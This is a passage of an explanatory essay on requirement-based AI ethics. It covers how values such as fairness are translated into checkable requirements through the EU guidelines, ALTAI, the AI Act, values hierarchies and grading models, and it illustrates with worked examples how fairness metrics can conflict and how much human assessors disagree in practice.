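# The limits of requirement-based AI ethics: expert interpretation and measurable compliance

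## What requirement-based AI ethics is

Requirement-based AI ethics is an approach that turns values, such as fairness or privacy, into requirements that developers can build an AI system to meet and that other people can later check. A value is something people hold to be good or worth protecting, but it doesn't specify what anyone should do about it. A requirement states what a system, or the organisation behind it, must do or be, in terms concrete enough to design for. In *Implementing AI Ethics*, Agbese, Khan and Mohanani (2023) say that companies can derive ethical requirements from guidelines, principles or codes, just as they derive legal requirements from laws.

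A tool that ranks job applicants might read their CVs, compare them with the job description, score each applicant and show recruiters a shortlist. An employer who wants this tool to be fair has a value, but still has to decide what the tool must do to be fair and how to check whether it does.

### Many principles, little guidance

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and universities published many statements of AI principles. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, counted more than 70 in three years, including statements from Google, IBM and Microsoft. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported at least 84 initiatives. The statements resembled one another, though a review of 84 documents by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, cited by Morley and colleagues, found no principle common to all of them. Transparency, justice and fairness,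 avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. In May 2019, the member countries of the OECD and six other states adopted a set of AI principles, and three days later a government-backed Beijing institute released fifteen largely similar ones.

Agreement at that level gave engineers little to work with. A developer who reads that AI must be fair still doesn't know which data to leave out, what to test, or when the system is good enough to release. Morley and colleagues describe developers as frustrated with abstract principles in their daily work, and cite a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. Morley and colleagues also worried that companies might exploit the vagueness, for example by picking whichever list suited their existing conduct or advertising ethics they did not practise. The interviews in *Software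 Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021) suggest that development projects had the same problem. Teams either left ethical requirements out or wrote them as high-level objectives that nobody could verify. Human, societal and environmental well-being, for example, sometimes appeared only as a stated aim of the project.

### The European line: guidelines, questionnaire, law

The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group but writes in her own name, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group explicitly aimed to go beyond another list of principles. Adherence would be voluntary, and a bare list could easily have become a public relations exercise. The group had 52 members from 28 countries and a range of professions and interest groups. Their draft of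 December 2018 drew more than 500 comments, some of which directly contradicted each other, and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out on 8 April 2019.

The group arranged the Guidelines from the abstract to the concrete. In the first chapter it drew four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. In the second chapter it derived seven "key requirements" from the four principles. The derivation is not one to one. The group connects human agency and oversight with autonomy, and privacy with the prevention of harm, but it traces societal and environmental well-being to fairness and the prevention of harm together. Condensed from the European Commission's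 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and with the applicant-ranking tool as illustration, the seven are:

| Key requirement | In brief | For a tool that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions and keep control of the system | Recruiters know how and when to overrule a ranking |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fall-back plan | The same CV gets the same score twice, and hiring can continue if the tool fails |
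| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it | The tool uses only the applicant data it needs |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know that they are dealing with AI | Applicants learn that software ranks them, and on what criteria |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, is accessible to all, and affected people have a say in it | The ranking does not push down women or applicants with disabilities |
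| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider effects on society, other living beings and future generations | The employer consults recruiters before the tool changes their work |
| Accountability | Someone answers for outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and redress exists | A rejected applicant can ask for a review |

The third chapter of the Guidelines contained a trial list of questions under each of the seven requirements. Organisations tested the list in the second half of 2019, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI interviewed fifty companies about it. In July 2020 the group published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations that develop, buy or use AI systems. Some questions call for a description, such as whether a human is involved in every decision or only monitors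 the system's operation. Many of the others concern precautions, such as whether the organisation has trained the people who exercise oversight, whether there is a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether the system could de-skill the workforce and what the organisation has done about it.

Before starting on ALTAI, an organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines how the system could affect rights such as non-discrimination, data protection and freedom of expression. It should then bring together a mixed team, which for the ranking tool might include the developers, a data scientist, the person who bought the software, a compliance officer, a manager, and the recruiters who will use it. The team works through seven sections, one for each key requirement, and may skip questions that do not apply or add its own. The Insight Centre's *How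 to complete ALTAI* explains the colours used in the online version. Questions on a white background are for describing the system, answers to blue questions feed into recommendations, and red text marks where the organisation rates its own compliance. At the end, the team receives a chart of its self-assessed adherence to the seven requirements and a list of recommendations. Nobody outside the organisation sees either, and the expert group expressly declined to guarantee the compliance of any system assessed in this way.

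The European Union introduced binding rules with the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act's recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. Recital 27 describes the seven key requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" that contribute to the design of trustworthy AI alongside the Act's own requirements. In *Recital 7*, which the Commission reproduces, the legislators added that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account.

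Binding requirements apply to the ranking tool. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a nearly identical tool that scores candidates and may show recruiters a "top 5". Although recruiters can override the tool, the Commission classes it as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and technical standards are to supply much of the detail.

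Researchers still use the seven key requirements to interpret the Act. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports a test of a tool that generates requirements under the Act for a particular system and links them to the seven. One of the two systems tested was for hiring. Experts examined 37 of the 250 generated requirements, and a majority accepted every link for 36 of them. One objection was to linking the Act's article on technical documentation to human oversight, because "creating a technical dossier alone does not operationally enable or assign human oversight". For example, documenting a tool that ranks job applicants does not in itself enable a recruiter to stop it.

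### From a value to an indicator

The ranking tool illustrates the difference between a value, a principle, a requirement and an indicator. The value is fairness. A principle turns it into a general norm, that AI systems should treat people fairly. This is phrased as an instruction, but it applies equally to a medical scanner and a hiring tool and doesn't specify what either must do. A requirement for the ranking tool might be that it must shortlist women and men at similar rates among applicants who meet the stated qualifications. Developers can design for that, but to check it they also need an indicator, which is a question or quantity for judging whether the requirement is met. Here the indicator could be the shortlisting rate for qualified women divided by the rate for qualified men.

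Suppose 200 qualified women apply and the tool shortlists 30 of them (15%), while 300 qualified men apply and it shortlists 60 (20%). The indicator is then 15/20, or 0.75. The tool fails if the employer counts only ratios of 0.8 or higher as similar, but passes if the employer sets the threshold at 0.7. The word "fairness" doesn't determine which threshold to use. It also doesn't determine whether to compare women with men, or whether to compare shortlisting rates or something else, such as how well the scores predict later job performance.

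ALTAI leaves the definition of fairness, and any threshold for it, to the people who complete the assessment. Its fairness section includes questions on whether the organisation considered other definitions before choosing its own, consulted the affected communities about the correct one, and has metrics to test the definition it applied.

People in the field use these terms more loosely than these distinctions suggest. The expert group's seven "requirements" appear as "principles" in the AI Act's recital. Both labels are defensible, because an item like "avoid unfair bias" falls between a general norm and something an engineer can test. The seven are best read as headings under which an organisation still has to write requirements for its own system.

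The requirements apply to a socio-technical system, which is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and practices through which it has its effects. Here, the system includes the ranking software, the recruiter who has ten minutes for four hundred applications, the manager who decided that only the top five get an interview, the wording of the job advertisement, employment law, and the applicants who have learned to write CVs for software. The same score can have different effects depending on how recruiters use it. A low score may do an applicant little harm if recruiters read every application and use the score as a second opinion, but it ends the application if they never open anything ranked below fifth.

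### The case for requirements, and two objections

The basic argument for the approach is practical. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for building AI responsibly, says every ethical requirement should have acceptance criteria so that a person or machine can later verify that the system meets it. A development team can then plan for the requirement from the start, as it would for speed or security. The catalogue advises revising or removing requirements that nobody can check. This is good engineering discipline, but the catalogue acknowledges in the same passage that some principles, such as human-centred values, are hard to validate quantitatively.

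Common requirements also make systems easier to compare. An employer choosing between two ranking tools can put the same questions to both vendors, which is hard when each vendor has its own ethics statement. Morley and colleagues saw this advantage even in the loose agreement of 2019, which they thought offered a shared benchmark for stating expectations and judging what developers deliver. Auditors also need a stated criterion, since an audit consists of comparing a system and its records with one.

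Specific requirements are also easier to enforce than general principles. A regulator can act on a missing risk assessment or an untested system, but it can hardly fine a company for insufficient respect for human dignity. There is some evidence that legal force matters to managers too. Agbese and colleagues interviewed ten executives of Finnish software companies, who generally took privacy and data governance seriously as a legal obligation but did not give other ethical requirements comparable standing. Ten interviews in one country are thin evidence, and they show what managers pay attention to, not whether the resulting systems treat people better. Still, the finding fits the history of the principles, which companies could endorse without giving anything up.

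Critics make two main objections. The first is that translating values into requirements depends on expert judgement at every step, so competent and sincere experts may arrive at different requirements for the same system. Mittelstadt argues that people can reasonably understand concepts such as fairness in conflicting ways, so agreement on a principle does not justify the particular requirements someone derives from it. Even *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026), which is about turning values into requirements, describes values as ambiguous, plural and dependent on context.

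The other objection is that preferring measurable criteria draws attention to the technical component and away from harms that arise in its use. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) warns that automated welfare and risk-assessment systems may reduce principles of fairness to numeric thresholds. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) holds that a system free of error and bias can still do harm. On this view, the ranking tool could pass every test its developers set and still be part of a hiring process that wrongs people.

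## How a value is translated into a requirement

The values hierarchy is a tool for showing how a general value leads to specific design requirements. Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology in Delft, proposed it in 2013, and in *Design for Values* (2015) he explains it using the housing of laying hens. The example does not involve AI, but its numbers are simple, and it is easy to see how much judgement went into them because legislators later changed them.

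### Values, norms and design requirements

The hierarchy has three layers. Values, such as animal welfare, are at the top. Norms are in the middle, and are rules for what people should do or avoid. In design, a norm usually specifies a property the product should have, such as enough living space for each hen. Design requirements, such as 450 cm² of floor per hen, are at the bottom.

Two relations connect the layers. Specification leads downwards, adding content to a general value until it fits a particular context. The upward relation is "for the sake of". Farmers give hens space for the sake of animal welfare, not the other way round. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) follows van de Poel in distinguishing four meanings of the phrase. A requirement may be a means to the value, a smaller goal that contributes to it, a condition that enables it, or the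 removal of an obstacle. The difference matters in practice because deleting photographs from CVs removes an obstacle to fairness in the tool that ranks job applicants, but the tool can still rank them unfairly.

Battery cages were the usual housing for laying hens in industrial countries. Their designers had long worked to measurable requirements for economic efficiency, such as eggs per hen and the weight of feed per weight of eggs. But they had none for animal welfare, and didn't know enough about hens to write any. Ethologists, biologists who study how animals behave in natural surroundings, supplied this knowledge. They used natural behaviour as the reference point, and treated its absence in a cage as a possible sign that the hen could not adapt. Over time they arrived at four norms: hens should have enough living space, nests to lay in, litter to scratch and dust-bathe in, and perches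 to rest on.

Governments then turned the norms into numbers. For cages brought into use after 1 January 1988, EU legislators required at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, which is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. They also set a minimum length of feeding trough, a minimum height and a maximum slope for the floor. These rules all specified the norm about space and left out nests, litter and perches, which a conventional battery cage could not provide. In 1999 the legislators decided to phase out the conventional cage by 2012. They required 750 cm² per hen in "enriched" cages, which also have a nest, litter and perches, and about 1,100 cm² in aviaries, where hens move between several levels.

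Nobody can deduce the requirement of 450 cm² per hen from the value of animal welfare, because a person can consistently accept that welfare matters and that hens need space, yet reject the number. Part of the reason is that the lower levels of the hierarchy depend on facts about the context, such as the type of housing. Van de Poel adds that some latitude remains even once the facts are known. In 1988 the legislators used that latitude to take account of economics, since they thought it undesirable to write requirements that would in effect forbid the cage most farmers used. So a requirement isn't automatically morally justified because the value behind it is. A farmer who gave each hen 450 cm² complied with the law, but could not cite that compliance as proof that the hens fared well.

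Some specifications are still better than others. Van de Poel wants the norms to be an appropriate response to the value and, together, a sufficient one. The 1988 rules do badly on sufficiency because they covered only one of the four norms. The 1999 rules do better, but these criteria don't determine whether an enriched cage should offer 750 cm² or 800 cm². Van de Poel expects several specifications to meet such criteria.

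Before a value can be specified, someone also has to decide what it means. Van de Poel calls this conceptualisation. It clarifies what a value already contains, whereas specification adds something new. The ethologists conceptualised welfare as the satisfaction of natural needs. Had they instead asked how hens feel and measured stress, they might have arrived at other norms. A blog post by the Delft Design for Values Institute, *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), rightly criticises the three-layer diagram for leaving this step out and proposes a fourth layer. The post borrows an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, in which designers have to build privacy into a hospital's patient records. They might let authorised staff see only particular fields. But if privacy means control over information about oneself, they might give only the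 patient access by default. A diagram that goes straight from "privacy" to norms would hide the decision about what privacy means.

For AI, Aizenberg and van den Hoven break privacy down in the same way. In one context, the people involved might take it to mean informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to have one's data erased. Consent then becomes an explicit opt-in, and confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. They add that these norms may be insufficient or irrelevant elsewhere, and that people may dispute the whole decomposition. Aizenberg and van den Hoven see the hierarchy as a way to organise that dispute, since each side can point to the step it rejects.

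### From a value to a grade

Checking a requirement involves operationalisation, which means choosing which observations will count as evidence. The VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators and observables), which Hallensleben and colleagues published in 2020 and later revised, is a method for doing this. A criterion defines when a value is fulfilled or violated, an indicator is a question about the criterion, and the observables are the possible answers, usually graded from A to G. The grades are used to give each value an overall letter, which appears on a label modelled on the one for energy efficiency.

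Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics: the VPCIO model*, add principles (the P) between values and criteria, on the grounds that a value describes a desirable state and doesn't yet guide action. They developed their version around a robot that searches for radiological hazards so that emergency crews don't have to enter the danger zone first. One path through their model runs from well-being to a question about the robot's operator:

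| Level | Entry | What someone had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Well-being | To have three values (well-being, justice and understanding), where the revised VCIO has five others |
| Principle | Beneficence, and under it "enhancing autonomy" | To place autonomy under well-being, although the two can come apart |
| Criterion | Enhancing human decision-making | To use this criterion and two more, on physical capabilities and on creativity |
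| Indicator | "Does the system encourage the user to make decisions?" | To ask about encouragement, and not, say, how often operators depart from the robot's suggestions |
| Observable | Grade A: the system "fully supports autonomous decision making" | To count it as full support if operators get all relevant information, no steering, and an equally easy way to pick another option |

None of these choices is strange, but each could have been made differently. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, for example, are values in the revised VCIO and principles in VPCIO. An assessor also has to decide what "all relevant information" means for an operator who is guiding a robot towards a radiation source.

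More choices remain after grading. Some indicators are "negative anchors", which means that the whole criterion fails if the system scores too low on them. In the original model, a grade of G causes this failure. Martin and colleagues argue that even a D may be too low for some systems. In their invented example, a robot gets a D for protection against attacks, where they would require at least a C, so the criterion fails. If the failure counts only at that level, averaging with other grades still gives the robot a B for well-being. If the failure carries all the way up, the same robot gets a D.

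For Martin and colleagues, whether failing a criterion also counts as failing the value behind it depends on the context. If the robot detects 95% of other people but only 50% of people of colour, they would count that as a failure of justice, because a missed person may die. If an app that swaps faces in photographs works less well for some skin tones, they allow that this might count only as a failure of the criterion, provided that users can see the low rating. Most people would probably agree that the robot's failure is worse, but that is an ethical judgement, and somebody still has to make it after the measuring is done.

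### Values as formal rules

Engineers who build autonomous systems have tried to make the translation more exact by writing requirements in a restricted language that software can analyse. The SLEEC language, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, has rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional exceptions and deadlines. Under one rule, a care robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed.

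Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that translates such rules into logic and searches for situations in which they cause trouble. It can find five kinds of problem:

- a rule that nobody can ever trigger without breaking some rule
- rules that conflict in particular situations
- a redundant rule, which changes nothing
- a set of rules so strict that the system can't do its job
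- a set that still permits some harm that the users of the tool have described

A care robot might have one rule to call the emergency services when the smoke alarm sounds, and another not to call them for a person on the floor who hasn't agreed to it. Each rule is sensible alone, but the robot can't obey both if the alarm sounds while that person is lying there. In a preliminary study, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, wrote 233 rules, and a tool helped find 40 problems in them. People checking the rules by eye would probably miss some of those problems.

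The 2026 method of Silva Junior and colleagues starts earlier, with the values themselves. In their example, a network of body sensors monitors a patient's health. They begin with autonomy, choose consent as its "proxy", write a goal about consent, and break it into tasks, which software turns into SLEEC rules. The checker then found a conflict that would arise if a patient who had agreed to full monitoring switched to partial monitoring while the system was tracking them outdoors. The new setting required the tracking to stop, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient's vital signs.

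Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve this conflict. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They resolved the conflict by agreeing that the system should anonymise the data and change how it transmits them, and by removing the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after the change in consent. Their agreement does not establish whether a patient who has asked for less monitoring would regard anonymised monitoring as respect for their autonomy, and Silva Junior and colleagues mention no patient at the session.

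Consistency concerns only how rules relate to each other, so a perfectly consistent set can still express a value badly. For example, Silva Junior and colleagues define the consent goal in words as restricting monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised, but the formula beside it forbids unauthorised sensors only when the patient's consent status is "full". Taken alone, the formula therefore permits them when consent is partial. Other rules may cover that case, but a search for contradictions would not expose the gap, because a narrower rule contradicts fewer things. The check for permitted harms could expose it if someone had thought to describe that harm. The tools are still useful because they help people learn early and precisely which of their rules conflict, although people then have to decide what to give up.

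### The objection, premise by premise

At each stage, then, someone makes a choice that the value doesn't dictate. The objection about expert judgement builds on this, and its steps are easier to assess separately:

1. Words for values, such as "fairness", are general.
2. Someone has to fill them in for a particular context.
3. Filling them in takes ethical, legal, technical and domain knowledge.
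4. More than one way of filling them in is defensible.
5. So competent experts may write different requirements for the same system.

Value words are general, but they still rule some things out. A ranking tool that rejected every woman would be unfair on any account of fairness that people seriously defend. Some readings of a value are also better than others. Van de Poel prefers to read freedom as the ability to make one's own choices rather than as the absence of external constraints, because people take on friends, families and promises, all of which constrain them, without feeling less free.

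The need for context is equally well supported. In an industrial plant where the main danger is an explosion, safety means making explosions less likely; in one where the main danger is a leak, it means containing or replacing the toxic substance. According to *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), units of the same company may also interpret fairness or transparency differently because of their region, sector or experience with responsible AI. This variation supports the objection less than it might seem to, because the objection is about different requirements for the same system. Two safety engineers could agree completely about both plants and still write different requirements for each.

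The hen case supports the claim about knowledge, since cage designers could not specify welfare without ethologists. Van de Poel also cites the "flying qualities" of aircraft, which designers and pilots took about twenty-five years to turn into reasonably well-defined requirements. In AI, the people translating values into requirements often lack part of the knowledge. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) examines guidance from the American and Australian defence establishments and finds that the US Department of Defense leaves difficult ethical assessments to practitioners who may not have the expertise. One of the department's units asks developers, among other things, whether they have identified the stakeholders, but gives no criteria for who counts as one.

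Not every project needs a full panel of experts, because laws and technical standards can relieve individual developers of some decisions. Once the EU had fixed the floor area per hen, for example, a cage designer could check compliance with a ruler. Whoever writes the law or standard exercises the judgement instead, and disputes about it move to the lawmaking or standard-setting process.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that there are several defensible ways to specify a value. In a 2024 handbook chapter, also called *Design for values*, van de Poel shows how a health app would differ under three established accounts of privacy, all of which have serious defenders. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously where it can and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what,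 and a database that records those decisions. On the third account, information should flow according to the norms of the setting, so that a doctor may see a diagnosis but an employer may not. Designers therefore have to establish those norms beforehand and build them into the app.

Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about procedures. From a review of the literature on AI governance, they identify five choices that anyone writing guidance for defence AI has to make. One is how finely to divide the system's life cycle. With too few stages, people overlook risks, and with too many, the guidance becomes unwieldy and soon goes out of date. Another is whom to involve, and whether to consult them or let them share in the decision. Broad participation serves justice and the public interest, but it is hard to do well and conflicts with secrecy. A third is whether accountability should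 aim at compliance, reporting, oversight or enforcement. An audit before deployment favours compliance, while a published assessment afterwards does more for transparency and public trust.

To audit an AI system, an organisation has to choose the scope, metrics and auditors. Internal auditors have better access, while external ones are more impartial. Quantitative metrics help to predict how a system will perform, but they can't capture how a principle like fairness changes between contexts. The organisation also has to choose how to make the system and its development transparent without disclosing sensitive information. Blanchard and colleagues offer advice on each choice but leave the decisions to the organisation, in consultation with stakeholders.

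These examples show that reasonable people hold alternative interpretations, but not that the alternatives are equally good. Further argument might one day show that one account of privacy is best, at least for health apps. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) takes the stronger view that no definitive answer exists and that someone always has to choose an interpretation, though it adds that ethical frameworks still guide the choice. The objection doesn't depend on that stronger view. It needs only the fact that no one can currently show the other side to be wrong, because developers have to write requirements now.

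The conclusion follows as a claim about what may happen, but only studies of assessors can show how often experts actually differ. Van de Poel also points out that people can agree on a set of design requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them. For example, someone who sees privacy as secrecy and someone who sees it as control could both require that an app never sell its data. The objection is strongest where different interpretations lead to different designs, as they easily do when experts measure fairness.

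### Two experts and one shortlist

Suppose the ranking tool handles 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and the tool selects 45 people, of whom 40 are qualified. In group B, 25 applicants are qualified, and the tool selects 23 people, of whom 20 are qualified.

One expert requires equal true-positive rates, meaning a qualified applicant should have the same chance of selection in either group. The tool selects 40 of 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 of 25 in group B. Both rates are 80%, so the tool meets this requirement.

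Another expert requires a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8, calculated over all applicants, whether or not they are qualified. The tool selects 45% of group A and 23% of group B, which gives a ratio of 23/45, or about 0.51, so it fails this requirement.

The tool's mistakes aren't the cause. A perfect tool that selected all 75 qualified applicants and nobody else would take 50 from group A and 25 from group B, for a ratio of 0.5. The cause is that the groups contain different shares of qualified applicants. A group's selection rate is

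selection rate = (true-positive rate × share qualified) + (false-positive rate × share unqualified),

where the false-positive rate is the proportion of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects. For group A this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, and for group B 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.23. With equal true-positive rates and unequal shares of qualified applicants, the selection rates can come close together only if the tool accepts many more unqualified people from group B.

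If group A's result stays the same, a ratio of 0.8 means selecting 36 people from group B. Only 25 of group B's applicants are qualified, so at least 11 of the 36 would be unqualified.

| Selection from group B | Selected | Qualified | Unqualified | True-positive rate | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 20 | 3 | 80% | 0.51 |
| Ratio of 0.8, with as few unqualified as possible | 36 | 25 | 11 | 100% | 0.80 |
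| Ratio of 0.8 and equal true-positive rates | 36 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.80 |

The bottom row shows that the employer can satisfy both experts at once, but 16 of the 36 people selected from group B would be unqualified, while five qualified applicants from the same group would be rejected. The employer could also keep group B's selections unchanged and select fewer people from group A, 28 at most. At least 12 of the 40 qualified people selected from group A would then lose their places.

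The expert who wants equal true-positive rates must defend the view that employers owe fairness in hiring mainly to qualified applicants. She must also explain why the employer may take the difference between 50 and 25 qualified applicants as given, even if it comes from unequal schooling or earlier discrimination. She relies on the label "qualified", which may be a poor measurement. Her requirement also does not cover unqualified applicants, of whom the tool selects 10% in group A and 4% in group B.

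The expert who wants the ratio has to argue that a group's share of opportunities matters in itself, or that the count of qualified applicants is too unreliable or too affected by past injustice to decide the question. He has to explain to the employer why it should interview at least 11 people who don't meet its stated criteria, or explain to at least 12 qualified people in group A why they lost their places. He also has to justify setting the threshold at 0.8.

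Each expert could draw a values hierarchy with fairness at the top. Under it, one would write that qualified applicants should have equal chances, and the other that groups should have similar access to interviews. Each requirement follows sensibly from its norm, and either hierarchy by itself would pass a rule check. Blanchard and colleagues argue that, in general, changing the metric also changes the normative outcome. Here the choice of metric decides whether the tool passes, and possibly who gets an interview. Both experts have calculated correctly. In van de Poel's terms, they disagree about the best conception of fairness, so neither better data about the tool nor a more careful specification would be enough to resolve their disagreement.

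## How much assessors differ in practice

An assessor is anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who judges whether a system meets its requirements. The fictional example of two experts arguing over the shortlist shows that assessors can disagree without anyone making a mistake, but not how often real assessors disagree. A few research groups have given the same material to several assessors and compared the results. The tasks ranged from completing a questionnaire about a whole system to classifying single sentences of law, and the amount of disagreement varied with the task.

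### One recommender, four assessments

The most direct test of a requirements questionnaire is *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. It applied ALTAI, the EU expert group's questionnaire, to a product recommender on an online marketplace for used goods. The recommender suggests products based on data including a user's browsing, earlier purchases and demographic characteristics. The three researchers, who specialise in human–computer interaction, AI and data protection, each completed the questionnaire separately. A senior manager and a senior technical employee from the platform completed a fourth assessment together.

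The researchers had prepared for this. They went through ALTAI together, each did a trial run of the section on human agency and oversight, and they discussed what they had found unclear before starting on the full questionnaire. Their results still differed widely (the scores are approximate):

| Assessor | Transparency | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0 | Fairness also 0, everything else low to middling |
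| Analyst 2 | 3 | Most others around 3, technical robustness 1.5 |
| Analyst 3 | 3 | Fairness below 1, societal and environmental well-being 3.5 to 4 |
| The platform's employees | 4 | Privacy 4, everything else 1 to 1.5 |

Transparency scores varied the most, from zero to about four. The platform's employees gave the highest score, although they too could not answer several questions about the recommender's inner workings because the platform had bought it off the shelf. The assessments agreed, in part, only on technical robustness and safety, which scored low in all four.

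Some of the variation comes from the form itself. The online version of ALTAI has no "don't know" option, so an assessor who lacks information has to guess. A zero for transparency may therefore mean that the assessor considers the recommender opaque, or that the assessor does not know. Tokas and colleagues also found many questions too general to interpret consistently, and several seemed to assume that the organisation had developed its own AI. For example, ALTAI recommends a "stop button" for safely aborting an operation, but it is unclear what that would be in an online shop. The assessors' different expertise and assumptions added to the variation.

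The study can't separate these causes. None of the assessors had the vendor's technical documentation, and the researchers chose not to ask for it because they wanted the conditions that buyers of AI normally face. They expect better documentation to reduce the differences that come from missing information, but not those that come from value judgements. In their view, evidence can in principle settle questions about robustness, whereas two fully informed people may still differ about fairness. The assessors all gave robustness low scores, which fits that view, but with only four assessments of one recommender, the study can't rule out that they did so because nobody outside the vendor had seen security tests.

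### Agreement beyond chance

Tokas and colleagues describe the inter-rater reliability in their study as low but do not calculate it. Inter-rater reliability is how far different assessors give the same rating to the same thing, corrected for chance. The correction matters because people who nearly always say yes will nearly always agree, whatever they are looking at. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

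alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is how much the assessors differ on the same item. Expected disagreement is how much two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings would differ. Alpha is 1 if the assessors always agree, 0 if they disagree as much as random draws would, and negative if they disagree more than that. When the ratings are scores from 1 to 5, larger gaps count for more.

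Suppose two raters check 20 requirements for the tool that ranks job applicants and say whether each one is clear. Each rater says "no" once, but about different requirements. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. The pot contains 40 answers, 38 of them "yes" and two "no". A random draw can produce a "yes" and then a "no", or the reverse, so the chance of two different answers is

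2 × (38/40) × (2/39) ≈ 0.097.

Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.097, or about −0.03. By this measure, two people who agree 90% of the time do slightly worse than chance. Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| The two raters' answers | Agreement | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "no" each, on different requirements | 90% | 0.10 | 0.097 | −0.03 |
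| One "no" each, on the same requirement | 100% | 0 | 0.097 | 1 |
| Ten "no" answers each, with two requirements on which they differ | 90% | 0.10 | 0.513 | about 0.8 |

The raters who each answered "no" ten times showed that they can separate clear requirements from unclear ones in much the same way. The raters who each answered "no" once, on different requirements, gave too little evidence to show whether they agree or disagree about what is unclear. If one of them had instead answered "no" on the same requirement as the other, alpha would have risen from −0.03 to 1. When nearly all the answers are the same, alpha depends on a few exceptions, and a value near zero mostly means that the raters had too little to disagree about.

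### Experts who approved almost everything

Assessors differed in the test of TERE4AI, a tool that generates requirements under the AI Act from a system's documentation. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* reports how five AI ethics experts, each with a doctorate or working towards one, rated a random sample of 37 requirements. They scored each requirement from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and clarity, and said whether it was specific to the system. In the table, a score of 4 or 5 counts as approval, and two experts agree if both approve or neither does.

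| Criterion | Requirements that a majority approved | Pairs of experts who agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 37 of 37 | 91% | −0.13 |
| Completeness | 37 of 37 | 93% | −0.12 |
| Clarity | 35 of 37 | 93% | 0.16 |
| Specific to the system | 36 of 37 | 92% | 0.15 |

Agreement above 90% is weak evidence that experts see the same faults, because experts who approve almost everything would agree nearly as often by chance. For example, when asked about the links to the seven key requirements, pairs of experts gave the same answer 90% of the time, but the frequency of "yes" answers alone would have produced 88% agreement. Alpha for that question was 0.18.

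The values are also negative because some raters score more generously than others. If one rater gives all 20 requirements a 5 and another gives them all a 4, they differ on every requirement, while two scores drawn at random from all 40 would differ only about half the time. Alpha is then about −0.95, even though both raters gave every requirement a high score. The TERE4AI experts showed a milder version of this pattern, with one giving every requirement a 5 for correctness and two giving most of them a 4.

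The figures don't show that the experts would pick out the same weak requirements, because the experts found hardly any. They don't show serious conflict either, since nobody gave a 1 and only two scores were as low as 2. Both 2s came from one expert, who objected that the word "must" created "an obligation not stated" in the Act. Another expert gave the same two requirements a 5 and described one of them as "correctly framed as optional". The averages hide this disagreement about what a text obliges someone to do.

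A sixth expert, who returned only part of the workbook, scored clarity below 4 for nine of 17 requirements. None of the other five did so for more than one of the same 17. The researchers reported the sixth expert's ratings separately, under a rule they made after the workbooks came back. Including these ratings would not have changed any majority and would have moved alpha by at most 0.03. Still, a panel of people like the sixth expert would have rated the tool much lower on clarity.

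The study's design probably encouraged approval too. The experts were not lawyers, came from the researchers' own network, and saw the tool's output before forming their own view. A better test of whether experts agree would mix flawed requirements in with the good ones.

### Judging compliance
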